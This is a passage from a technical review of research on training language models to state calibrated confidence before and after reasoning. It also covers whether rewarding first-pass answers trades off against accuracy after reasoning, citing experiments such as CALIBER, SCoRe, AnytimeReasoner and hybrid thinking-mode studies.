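If a model is calibrated both before and after it thinks, thinking should raise its confidence on some attempts and lower it on others, with no change on average. If thinking predictably makes a model more confident, its confidence is miscalibrated before thinking, after thinking, or both.

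### Training both estimates together

CALIBER's reward has four equally weighted parts: a right answer, the correct format, and the accuracy of the confidence estimates before and after thinking. When Finlay and colleagues used all four from the start, the estimates before thinking soon collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. The training method compares attempts at the same question, which all share one target for the estimate before thinking. If the model states nearly the same estimate in every attempt, that part of the reward barely varies, and the other parts dominate the comparison.

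They solved this with a warm-up that trained only the early estimate and the format. It took 400 of the 500 training steps for the 7B model and 100 for the 30B model. The table shows the results on mathematics problems like those in training. The middle row shows the results of training with Damani and colleagues' reward, with a single confidence estimate after thinking.

| Training | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
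|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Confidence after thinking only | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

For the 7B model, adding the early estimate improved every measure of calibration. For the 30B model, it made almost no difference on these problems, because training the later estimate alone had already brought ECE down to 0.029.

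The models did use their chains of thought to revise their confidence. In mathematics, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 8.1 when it was wrong. In one problem, 196 people have caught flu after two rounds of infection, and the question is how many people each person infects per round. The model started at 80%. It then set up an equation with no whole-number solution, guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 30%. (The right answer is 13.)

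All of these calibration scores are for the confidence after thinking. Finlay and colleagues don't score the early estimate in the same way, but they report its average for right and wrong answers. Weighting these averages by accuracy gives the overall means:

| Questions | 7B accuracy | 7B confidence, before → after | 30B accuracy | 30B confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 75% → 77% | 82% | 93% → 83% |
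| GPQA (science) | 38% | 52% → 43% | 58% | 89% → 59% |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 59% → 71% | 57% | 89% → 68% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 37% → 35% | 5% | 88% → 45% |

In mathematics, the 7B model's confidence was close to its accuracy both before and after thinking. Thinking barely changed its average confidence, as expected when both estimates are calibrated. Its confidence before thinking averaged 79% on questions it went on to answer correctly and 63% on the others, so it had some ability to tell them apart in advance.

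The 30B model's early estimates were far too high in every subject and almost the same for right and wrong answers (94% and 91% in mathematics). Its confidence after thinking was accurate in mathematics and science only because it learned to lower these estimates greatly. The shorter warm-up may be the cause, but Finlay and colleagues didn't test a longer one on this model.

On TriviaQA, thinking took the 7B model from slightly underconfident to 8 points overconfident. But the difference between its confidence in right and wrong answers grew from 13 points to 27.

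### What happened when the targets were swapped

Finlay and colleagues trained versions with the targets swapped to test whether each estimate needs its own target. In mathematics, the swapped 7B model did slightly better than CALIBER on accuracy (79.3% against 78.0%), ECE (0.024 against 0.028) and Brier score (0.126 against 0.130), but had a lower AUROC. It also had a better Brier score and AUROC on GPQA. At 30B, CALIBER was clearly better in mathematics, with an ECE of 0.022 against 0.087. On the three other question sets, CALIBER had the lower ECE at both sizes, for instance 0.111 against 0.256 on TriviaQA at 30B.

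These results favour matched targets for new subjects, but the training schedules also differed. Unlike CALIBER's warm-up, the swapped models' warm-up rewarded right answers, which could explain the swapped 7B model's higher accuracy. The swapped warm-up also lasted 400 steps, four times as long as CALIBER's for the 30B model, so some of that model's large differences may come from the schedule.

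Asking for confidence first can also affect the reasoning that follows. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained small models on examples labelled with the models' own success rates. When a 3-billion-parameter model stated its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell below its level before training. When it stated its confidence afterwards, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% and ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057. ECE still fell to about 0.11 with randomly assigned labels, so much of the improvement didn't depend on learning which questions were hard. CALIBER lost only a little accuracy, which suggests that an early estimate doesn't have to do much harm, but the two methods differ in too many ways to show why their results differ.

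### Models that rarely state low confidence

The collapse that CALIBER's warm-up prevents is a wider problem. Wang and colleagues found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that a model actually writes. If the model writes value i with probability πᵢ, and that value earns uᵢ on average while the model's overall average is J, the push towards the value is

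$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 50% in the other. Training then pushes the model towards 50% about 25 times more weakly than if it stated the two numbers equally often.

This seems to limit how well models learn to adjust their confidence to difficulty. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

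To solve this, Wang and colleagues added a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 replies to each question, replaced the stated confidence in each with a mixed target, and chose training examples so that every level of confidence appeared equally often. They trained the model's confidence on all the replies but its reasoning only on the correct ones, so that it wouldn't learn to repeat its mistakes. Adding this stage lowered the ECE of Damani and colleagues' method from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 in other subjects. Calibration also improved with all four other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, and average accuracy rose by more than a point.

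Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model write a number. They measure confidence as the probability of the high-confidence token divided by the total probability of both. This can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to sample a better number. In one run on mathematics, the method had an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933, compared with averages of 0.159 and 0.831 for Damani and colleagues' method.

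They also found that the number a model writes doesn't reflect everything it has learned. They averaged the digits the RLVR model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one number it wrote. This raised its AUROC in mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 with no further training.

### Separate confidence in the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) add a different second estimate. Their model states its confidence that its reasoning is correct as well as its confidence in the answer. They subtract two further penalties from Damani and colleagues' reward, one for any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and one for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

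For Qwen3-8B, this lowered ECE from 0.16 to 0.15 in mathematics and from 0.22 to 0.17 in other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy in both. However, the extra penalties mean that honesty no longer earns the most. If both have weight w, the best confidence in an answer with a chance p of being right is

$$\frac{p}{1 + w\,p(1-p)}$$

which is always a little below p for uncertain answers. With w = 1, a model that is right half the time should state 40%. Such a bias helps on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, without making them better at spotting their errors. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. Its ECE in new subjects fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but its AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely better than a coin. Qwen3-8B's AUROC did rise, from 0.66 to 0.69, so the bias probably isn't the whole effect.

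### New subjects and larger models

Calibration training carries over only partly to new subjects. The table compares ECE on questions like those in training with ECE on other subjects, and the last column gives the RLVR result on the other subjects.

| Training | Same subject | New subjects | RLVR, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, trivia | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
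| Finlay and colleagues, 7B, mathematics | 0.028 | 0.082 to 0.296 | 0.317 to 0.789 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.515 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

A model's confidence estimates can be much better than those from RLVR and still be of little use. On GPQA, CALIBER's 7B model had a Brier score of 0.246 (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by stating 38% confidence on every question. On SimpleQA it scored 0.163, while a constant 5% would have scored 0.048. It did beat a constant on TriviaQA, scoring 0.173 against 0.233.

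Accuracy can also drop more outside the training subject. In other subjects, Damani and colleagues' mathematics-trained model scored 1.6 points lower than the RLVR model, although their trivia-trained model scored 2.3 points higher. When Finlay and colleagues trained the 30B model with Damani and colleagues' reward, its accuracy on GPQA was 42.8%, compared with 59.9% with RLVR and 58.0% with CALIBER. Finlay and colleagues report one training run per method, so chance may account for some of the difference between methods.

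All these experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters, and most used 8 billion or fewer. Finlay and colleagues trained for only 500 steps. Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model that thinks for tens of thousands of tokens and uses tools. A larger model may estimate its own limits more accurately, but the 30B model's early estimates were worse than the 7B model's, so scale alone may not fix early estimates.

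The correct estimate before thinking also depends on how the model will think afterwards. If a model solves a question 40% of the time with a small thinking budget and 80% of the time with a large one, the correct early estimate is different for each budget. Finlay and colleagues trained their early estimates under a single length limit. Later training that improves the answers given after thinking, or shifts accuracy between them and first answers, would make the old estimates wrong even if the model's knowledge of the subject hadn't changed.

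## Can training trade first-pass accuracy against accuracy after reasoning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards only the answer at the end of the chain of thought. Developers can also reward the answers a model gives after less thinking, or after none. If A_b is the model's accuracy with a thinking budget of b tokens, such training maximises a weighted sum:

$$\sum_b w_b A_b, \qquad \sum_b w_b = 1$$

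Ordinary RLVR puts all the weight on accuracy at the largest reasoning budget. A trade-off exists if, with the same training compute, moving weight towards one end of the range of budgets lowers accuracy at the other end.

Suppose there are only two reasoning budgets, zero and the maximum, and training always finds the model with the highest weighted accuracy across them. Moving weight to first answers can't raise accuracy after reasoning. A new model that was better after reasoning would have to be worse on first answers, since otherwise it would have scored higher than the old model under the old weights too. But worse first answers count for more under the new weights, so the old model would still score higher. If changing the weights improves accuracy at both budgets in practice, the earlier training hadn't found the best model.

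When either first-pass accuracy or accuracy after reasoning falls, there are several possible causes. The same weights produce both answers, so changes that improve one may harm the other. Training may also credit the wrong stage, for example by reinforcing a bad first attempt because a good second one followed it. And the supposedly direct answer may contain reasoning, in which case its accuracy depends on how much the model writes.

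### Rewarding answers at several budgets

*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of this trade-off. Its method, AnytimeReasoner, lets a model think for up to 8,000 tokens and then cuts the chain of thought at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut, the software closes the thinking block and the model writes four short answers, which a checker grades. The reward is a weighted sum of the accuracies at the four cuts.

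Each part of the chain gets credit only for answers that come after it. Suppose all cuts have equal weight, and the answers are wrong at the first two and right at the last two. The text before the 6,000-token cut then gets a reward of 0.5 and the text after it 0.25, whereas ordinary RLVR would reward every token equally. The method also subtracts a baseline that depends partly on accuracy at earlier cuts, so the model gains little by writing more once it has the right answer.

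Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 40,000 mathematics problems with three weightings. The first put all the weight on the 8,000-token budget, the second weighted the four budgets equally, and the third weighted them in proportion to their length. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average accuracy over 32 budgets up to 8,000 |
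|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| Ordinary RLVR | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, all weight on 8,000 | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, weight in proportion to length | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 52.5% | 46.0% |

Weighting all budgets equally, instead of putting all the weight on the longest one, raised average accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered final accuracy by only 0.2 points, so any trade-off within this range of weightings is at most slight. Equal weighting helped most at small budgets, and the three versions had similar accuracy at large ones.

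How well the training worked mattered more than how the rewards were weighted. The first AnytimeReasoner version rewards the same final accuracy as ordinary RLVR, but with less noisy credit assignment and separate training in answering from unfinished chains, and it scored about 2 points higher on both measures. Qi and colleagues also tested ordinary training with rewards added at the earlier cuts. Final accuracy rose even though the final answer now had only 40% of the reward weight, and the chains became shorter. Ordinary training was evidently not close to the limit where improving first-pass accuracy would have to reduce accuracy after reasoning, or the reverse.

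The experiment is weaker evidence about first answers, because the smallest budget in training was 2,000 tokens. An 8,000-token chain includes those first 2,000 tokens, so a better start helps at every budget, whereas an answer with no thinking shares no text with the chain. All three versions also received the same training in writing answers at the four cuts, and only the reward for the thinking differed. Putting all the weight on one end of the budget range for both the answers and the thinking might have produced a larger difference.

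Qi and colleagues offer a proof that, if the model always extracts the best answer from its chain, final accuracy is at least the weighted average of accuracy across reasoning budgets and at most that average divided by the weight on the largest budget. With four equal weights, an average of 20% allows a final accuracy anywhere from 20% to 80%, so the proof doesn't rule out a trade-off.

### Training a second attempt without losing the first

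Researchers met the credit problem earlier, when they tried to train models to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had models solve a problem, then told them the solution might contain an error, without revealing whether it did. Both attempts contained step-by-step working, so the first attempt was not a first answer in the strict sense.

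In one example, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7. The model's first attempt reached 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. The second attempt replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, and correctly got 3 from 4 × 6 × 1 = 24.

Such corrections were rare before training. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of the problems right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. It changed a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6% of all problems and a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

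Rewarding the second attempt improved both attempts, but the second improved no more than the first. A model can get the second attempt right by correcting a mistake, or by solving the problem the first time and repeating its answer. Both earn the same reward on the training problems. The model soon learned to repeat its first answer, so it produced few corrections that training could reinforce.

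Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, therefore starts with a stage that rewards only the second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the untrained model, so the model can increase its reward mainly by revising better. A second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and an equal penalty for the reverse. The table shows results on 500 mathematics problems.

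| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without its first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

Compared with training on single attempts, SCoRe scored 1.8 points lower on the first attempt and 5.0 points higher on the second. The first-attempt loss is weak evidence of a trade-off, because it amounts to only nine problems and could easily be chance. Even if the loss is real, training on single attempts would give the better weighted sum only if first attempts carried more than about 74% of the weight.

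Revision improved mostly because the model kept more of its right answers. The share of problems it changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share it changed from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

SCoRe training produced more real correction in programming. On the HumanEval test, it raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro's second attempts from 56.7% to 64.6% and nearly doubled the share of problems the model fixed on its second attempt, to 15.2%. First-attempt accuracy fell only slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems.

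### When the reward itself creates a trade-off

SCoRe's first stage doesn't work on every model. When Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, the reward fell to zero. This model nearly always copied its first program. Among its wrong second attempts, 93% were almost identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The penalty that kept the first attempt from changing therefore kept the second from changing too. Training no longer collapsed when the researchers first taught the model to write a different second program.

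This is good evidence that the two answers can interfere with each other through shared weights. The model wasn't necessarily too small to do both tasks, since changing its initial behavior was enough to prevent the collapse.

Cho and colleagues' own method, CoCoS, drops the penalty and gives both attempts one combined reward. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of software tests that the two programs pass, the reward is

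$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + \gamma r_1 = r_2 - (1-\gamma)\,r_1$$

For programs that pass all the tests or none, the rewards are:

| First → second program | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0, training often made the first program worse, because only a bad first program leaves room for improvement. With γ = 1, the first program didn't count, and the model again failed to learn to correct itself. With γ = 0.5, which the researchers chose, the model got 45.0% of problems right on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second. Before training, it had scored 43.8% and 44.6% when given three worked examples.

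Cho and colleagues say that this choice protects the first answer, but a wrong program followed by a right one still earns twice as much as two right ones. The first answer is protected because the model rarely fixes its mistakes. With γ = 0.5, a right first program earns k − 0.5 on average, where k is the probability that the model keeps it right, and a wrong one earns f, the probability that the model fixes it. After training, k was 96% and f was 20%, so a right first program earned 0.46 on average and a wrong one 0.20. If the model learned to fix more than 46% of its mistakes and k stayed the same, the reward would favour wrong first programs. A developer could easily mistake the resulting drop in first-answer accuracy for a limit of the model.

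### One model with two modes

Hybrid models can answer with or without thinking using the same weights, so comparing the two modes avoids differences between separate models. But a model may still reason in no-thinking mode. Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem in that mode on the 2024 AIME, so the gap between its scores, 63% with thinking and 24% without, reflects long versus shorter reasoning.

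In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each to see what a model loses when it is trained for both modes. One version was trained only on long chains of thought, one only on direct solutions, and the hybrid version on five chains of thought for every four direct solutions.

| Training examples | Thinking, MATH500 | Thinking, AIME 2024 | No thinking, MATH500 | No thinking, AIME 2024 |
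|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought | 86.7% | 33.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Direct solutions | not tested | not tested | 53.1% (430 tokens) | 2.3% (583 tokens) |
| Both | 86.1% | 29.3% | 77.4% (2,971 tokens) | 5.0% (854 tokens) |

With thinking on, the hybrid version was almost as accurate on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, as the version trained on 80,000 reasoning chains, although it was trained on only about 44,000. It scored 4 points lower on AIME, which may be a real loss, but that test has only 30 problems. With thinking off, it was 24 points more accurate on MATH500 than the version trained on direct solutions, but its replies were seven times as long and full of words such as "wait". Much of that gain probably came from reasoning that leaked into the replies.

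Wang and colleagues then reduced the leakage by training on more examples and teaching long reasoning before mixing in direct solutions. On MATH500, this cut the average no-thinking reply from 1,086 tokens to 586 without lowering accuracy. They conclude that the recipe preserves accuracy in both modes, but on their science and mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy without thinking fell from 81.0% to 60.6% as replies shrank from 2,014 tokens to 957. Accuracy with thinking stayed at 84.7%. The earlier no-thinking accuracy on those questions had apparently depended on the extra text.

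They suggest that chains of thought dominate training and interfere with learning to answer briefly, but they haven't tested this explanation.

### Gains from leaked thinking

Reinforcement learning can increase the leakage. In October 2026, *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reported training Qwen3-8B on mathematics in no-thinking mode only. Its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its average reply grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Before this training, the model scored 74% in thinking mode.

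To find the source of the gain, the researchers identified eight directions in each layer of the untrained model's activations that distinguish thinking from not thinking. They then reset the trained model's activations along these directions to the untrained model's values while it wrote its answers. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, which removed 75% of the gain, and replies shrank from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Resetting eight directions chosen for their general variability removed only 22%. Copying the trained model's values into the untrained one transferred half of the gain.

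The researchers also exaggerated the effect of training by multiplying the change it made to the model's weights. With larger multiples, the model began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, even though none was open. The marker appeared about 91% of the way through the reply, almost exactly where it appears in thinking mode. Accuracy rose to at most 72%, just short of the untrained model's score with thinking.

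This is strong evidence that most of the gain came from reasoning the model could already do. The remaining quarter, about 5 points, could be a real improvement in direct answering, or it could be chance, since each score is based on only 180 replies. The experiment also doesn't show what happened to accuracy in thinking mode.

In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models in thinking and no-thinking modes and tested each in both. They also trained a version in an intermediate mode. They had noticed that an opening "Okay" largely triggers Qwen3's long reasoning, while the line break after the empty thinking block largely keeps it in no-thinking mode. Their Mid-Think prompt contains both cues and produces medium-length reasoning. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

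| Mode used in reinforcement learning | Tested without thinking | Tested with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% (4,520 tokens) | 71.6% (16,847 tokens) |
| Thinking | 19.3% (7,624 tokens) | 69.8% (13,330 tokens) |
| No thinking | 62.9% (13,591 tokens) | 72.0% (18,980 tokens) |
| Mid-Think | 27.6% (7,114 tokens) | 72.4% (15,318 tokens) |

Training in no-thinking mode raised accuracy in that mode by 42 points and didn't lower accuracy with thinking. But the model's no-thinking replies also tripled in length, becoming longer than those of the thinking-trained version in thinking mode. The model was no longer answering directly, so the result isn't strong evidence against a trade-off.

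Training in thinking mode slightly lowered accuracy in both modes, probably because attempts were limited to about 16,000 tokens. The untrained model's reasoning chains averaged roughly that length, so many attempts must have been cut off. The limit may also explain why thinking-mode training lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's accuracy with thinking from 68.7% to 61.1%. Mid-Think's 72.4% is 0.8 points above the untrained model's 71.6%, though Yang and colleagues present it as an improvement over 69.8%.

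One result looks like a trade-off. When Qwen3-4B was trained on science problems without thinking, its GPQA accuracy rose from 36.9% to 40.4% without thinking but fell from 53.2% to 48.7% with thinking. However, training in thinking mode lowered accuracy with thinking even more, to 47.3%, so the loss can't be due simply to training on direct answers.

### Training both modes together

*TACLer* (Lai and Nissim, 2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for right answers in both modes. Training started with problems that the model could work through within the length limit, 78% of which it already got right. The table shows accuracy and length averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

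| | No thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.1% (3,021 tokens) | 47.8% (9,525 tokens) |
| After training | 57.1% (4,653 tokens) | 59.0% (5,389 tokens) |

Both modes improved greatly, but they also became nearly the same. Replies without thinking went from 32% of the length of replies with thinking before training to 86% afterwards.

A comparison of two models after 280 training steps each comes closer to varying the weights. When answering without thinking, the model trained only in that mode averaged 51.5%, while the model trained both with and without thinking averaged 48.1%. However, the second model's replies were also a third shorter, which could explain the entire 3.4-point difference. A fair comparison would hold reply length constant.

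The better evidence that thinking can improve direct answers is an observation that led Lai and Nissim to their method. They tested DeepScaleR, which other researchers had trained to reason at length, in no-thinking mode. It was more accurate than its base model at every difficulty level, and its replies were shorter. Reasoning that leaked into the replies would normally have made them longer, so some of the skill from long reasoning seems to have carried over to shorter solutions here.

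### Distilling deliberated answers into direct ones

Lai and Nissim describe such a transfer as compressing reasoning into shorter replies. A developer can also try to produce it directly by distilling a model into itself, which means having the model think about many questions and then training it to give the resulting answers without the chains of thought. Similarly, some people in the bat-and-ball experiment worked out the solution once and gave correct first answers afterwards.

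In 2024, Deng, Choi and Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, to multiply with written steps and then removed the steps a few at a time. The model eventually multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. The same year, Yu and colleagues distilled several methods of deliberation into direct answers, but could not do so with chain-of-thought reasoning in mathematics. A fixed procedure that the model can practise thousands of times is probably easier to learn this way than the varied reasoning that new problems require.

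How a developer picks training answers would also affect the model's confidence. Suppose six of ten reasoning chains end in A and four in B. If the developer trains the direct answer on all ten results, the best fit is a 60% probability of A, which matches the share of chains that chose it. If the developer keeps only the majority answer, the best fit is 100%. Direct accuracy on this question may be no worse, since A is the most likely answer either way, but the second procedure trains the model to be overconfident. Training on all ten results would still copy any error that most of the chains share.

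Training can also shift accuracy from one kind of question to another. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer of about equal length. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to prefer one style or the other. Models that preferred deliberate answers did better at arithmetic and symbolic problems, while those that preferred intuitive answers did better at common-sense questions. As the mixture shifted from one style to the other, accuracy changed steadily between the two extremes. The experiment shows that the best mixture depends on the questions, but it varied the style of a model's answers, not whether the model thought first.

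To show that distillation or any other training has improved first answers, researchers need to measure accuracy with no reasoning tokens. In the competition-mathematics experiment described earlier, forced answers were right less than half as often as answers given when researchers only asked for a direct reply. Qi and colleagues report accuracy from very small budgets upwards, but they allow 128 tokens for the answer, which leaves room for some working. All the hybrid-model results above come from replies hundreds or thousands of tokens long.

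### An experiment on accuracy and calibration

All these experiments measure only accuracy. CALIBER trains confidence before and after thinking, but both estimates are for the answer given after thinking, so it can't show whether improving the calibration of first answers makes answers after reasoning worse.

A suitable experiment would start several copies of one model and train each with a different weight w on first answers:

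$$R = w\,\bigl[c_0 - (q_0-c_0)^2\bigr] + (1-w)\,\bigl[c_1 - (q_1-c_1)^2\bigr]$$

Here c₀ and c₁ record whether the forced and deliberated answers are right, and q₀ and q₁ are the confidence stated with each. This applies Damani and colleagues' calibration reward to both answers. Researchers would vary the weight w from 0 to 1 in steps, with several training runs at each value, then measure accuracy, Brier score, ECE and AUROC for both answers on the same new questions.

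The forced answer would have to be too short for any reasoning to leak into it. The reward for each answer should affect only the text that produced it, so that the model can't increase its reward by making its first answer worse. To test whether shared weights cause interference between the two modes, a further run could give each mode its own small set of additional trainable weights. If a loss of accuracy disappeared in that run, sharing weights would have been the cause.

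A forced answer needs only a handful of tokens, while a chain of thought may need thousands, so a developer could add forced answers to ordinary training and keep nearly all the deliberated attempts with the same amount of computation. The test sets would have to be much larger than AIME. At 50% accuracy, the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is larger than most of the losses reported above. With 5,000 questions each, the standard error would be 1 point.

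Calibration could show a trade-off even if accuracy didn't. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning, which did little harm because its accuracy was nearly the same too. Suppose a model also stated the same confidence in both modes, but got 24% of its first answers and 63% of its deliberated answers right, as Qwen3-8B did. If both answers had equal weight, the best single confidence would be 43.5%, which would leave the model overconfident by 19.5 points in its first answers and underconfident by 19.5 points in its deliberated ones. Changing the weight w would only shift error between the two modes until the model learned to state a different confidence in each.
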